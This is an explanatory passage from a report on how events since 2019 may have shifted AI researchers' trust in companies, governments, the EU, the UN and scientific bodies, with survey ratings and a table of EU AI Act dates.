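In 2019, DeepMind was part of Google's parent company but ran separately from Google's own AI research group, Google Brain. Google merged the two in April 2023 to form Google DeepMind. Researchers who trusted DeepMind because of its distance from Google's commercial products might trust the merged laboratory less.

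The merger also complicates any repeat of the survey. Pooling the 230 ratings that Google and DeepMind received in 2019 gives a mean of

(131 × 1.35 + 99 × 1.37) / 230 = 1.36.

This is a reasonable baseline for Google DeepMind, but some respondents may have rated Google with its search engine and advertising in mind.

Other events since 2019 could have moved opinion of Google in either direction. In 2024 two of DeepMind's scientists, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. The laboratory had made millions of AlphaFold's predictions freely available. In February 2025, Google dropped a promise not to develop AI for weapons. It had made that promise in 2018, after the protests over Project Maven.

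Facebook's parent company renamed itself Meta in 2021. The new name may remind people less of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and from 2023 Meta let outside researchers download many of its language models. Both changes could have raised the company's rating above the 0.58 that Facebook received in 2019. A new survey could separate the effect of the name from that of the company's conduct by showing "Facebook" to half the respondents and "Meta" to the other half.

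Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, and several other leading developers are too new to have a 2019 rating. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot date from the same year. The older companies' ratings are a poor substitute. Western companies' ratings ranged from 0.58 to 1.50, so knowing that a developer is American barely helps predict how much researchers would trust it.

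The ratings of the three Chinese companies, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba, were closer together, between 0.50 and 0.69. All three were large consumer businesses when researchers rated them, whereas DeepSeek and Moonshot are AI laboratories. DeepSeek and Moonshot have released the weights of their main models (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves), so outsiders can run and test them. Researchers might trust the two laboratories more for that, or less because anyone can misuse a model once its weights are public.

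### Governments and militaries

The US government has become much more directly involved in the release of AI models. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary scheme that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before their release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again 19 days later. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that this is a licensing system in practice.

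Researchers who want someone outside the companies to check new models might welcome early access. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models could reduce trust in the government, since it showed that the government could stop a release without a licensing law that sets out when it may do so. The same researcher could hold both opinions, and a single trust rating would average them.

In September 2026 several companies signed a voluntary accord with the president. Six of them agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Of the six, only Google, Meta and OpenAI were on GovAI's list; the others are Anthropic, SpaceX and the chip maker Nvidia. Independent audits could raise trust in the companies and in the government that asked for them, but companies can abandon a voluntary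 commitment, and as of early December the first deadline had not passed.

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by mid-November, although OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill before it, according to Barmann. State governments have filled part of the gap. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June, and California's attorney general, who had helped shape the company's new structure, sued it later. GovAI's list included no state governments, so the US government's rating of 0.94 is a poor guide to what researchers think of the state officials now suing OpenAI.

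In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, the US military used Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing American officials blame over-reliance on AI, among other failures, for a strike that killed about 120 children at a school. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The war seems more likely to have lowered than raised researchers' trust in the US military, though some may instead blame old intelligence or commanders for the school strike. No published survey seems to have measured the effect.

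### Have the most trusted bodies gained power?

The organisations that researchers trusted most had little power over AI in 2019. Since then the EU has passed a law that binds AI companies, and the UN has set up a scientific panel. The other three bodies at the top of the ranking still have little power.

The EU's 2024 AI Act bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for others according to their risk. It classes systems for screening job applicants or assessing people's credit as high-risk, for example. The EU has since postponed the rules for these systems in amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. The table combines dates from the original Act with dates from Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), Lewis Silkin (2026) and HaystackID.

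| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| New general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models already on the market by then | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| New bans covering intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

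The rules for general-purpose models matter most for the companies on GovAI's list. Developers must document how they trained and tested a model, and those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The amendments kept these duties and, according to Orrick, gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

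Researchers could see the 16-month delay for stand-alone high-risk systems as a sign that the EU listens to practical objections, or that it gives in to industry. The amendments also narrowed parts of the law. Machinery with AI functions now only has to meet its own sector's safety rules, and HaystackID notes that AI that only assists users or improves performance no longer automatically counts as high-risk. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, describes the law's basic approach of grading rules by risk as intact.

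The EU's power over AI could also make it less popular with researchers than it was in 2019, when it scored 1.98. Few researchers had dealt with an EU rule written specifically for AI at that time. Many have since had to comply with one or seen colleagues do so, and their opinion of the EU may depend on whether they found the work useful.

The EU's AI Act does not apply to military uses of AI, so it gives the EU no power over armed forces, the institutions that researchers trusted least.

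The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. The members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, serve for three years and must publish a report every year. The panel has scientific standing but no power to regulate. *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, from the UN Innovation Network, describes the panel's mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political".

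The panel released its first findings on 1 July 2026. It warned that safeguards could not keep up with AI's growing capabilities (United Nations, 2026), and it will publish a full report in 2027. According to Haas, experts in this position can influence states, but governments decide whether to act.

The United States, home to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, opposed the panel from the start. The General Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Russia, China and European countries voted in favour. Two of the UN's 193 members abstained, which leaves 72 that cast no vote. The panel's advice would not have much effect unless the United States followed it.

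The panel might still raise researchers' trust in the UN, because it puts scientists in charge of one part of the UN's work on AI, and in 2019 researchers rated scientific organisations 0.38 higher than the UN. But a researcher could admire the panel and still have a low opinion of the UN as a whole. A survey would have to list the two separately to show whether researchers rate them differently.

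The intergovernmental research organisation that researchers rated 2.08 still does not appear to exist. The idea has become more popular, and in February 2025 the European Commission used the phrase "CERN for AI" to promote a plan for very large computing centres that would give scientists and companies access to computing power. CERN has its own treaty and staff, and its member states share its budget. No AI laboratory on that model seems to have opened.

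The Partnership on AI, rated 1.89, publishes voluntary guidance for its members. In 2023 it issued recommendations for releasing powerful models safely. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the partnership in 2020 because it saw no sign that the partnership had changed its member companies' behaviour. That criticism could lower trust among researchers who know of it, but many may not. The partnership's influence is hard to measure, because a company that follows the guidance might have done the same without it.

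Scientific associations, which were rated highest at 2.12, have most influence over what researchers publish. In 2020, NeurIPS first required authors to describe how their work might affect society, and it rejected four papers that year on ethical grounds after consulting advisers, as Zhang and colleagues note. Such a rejection matters much more to a doctoral student who needs publications to find a job than to a company that can release a model without submitting a paper.
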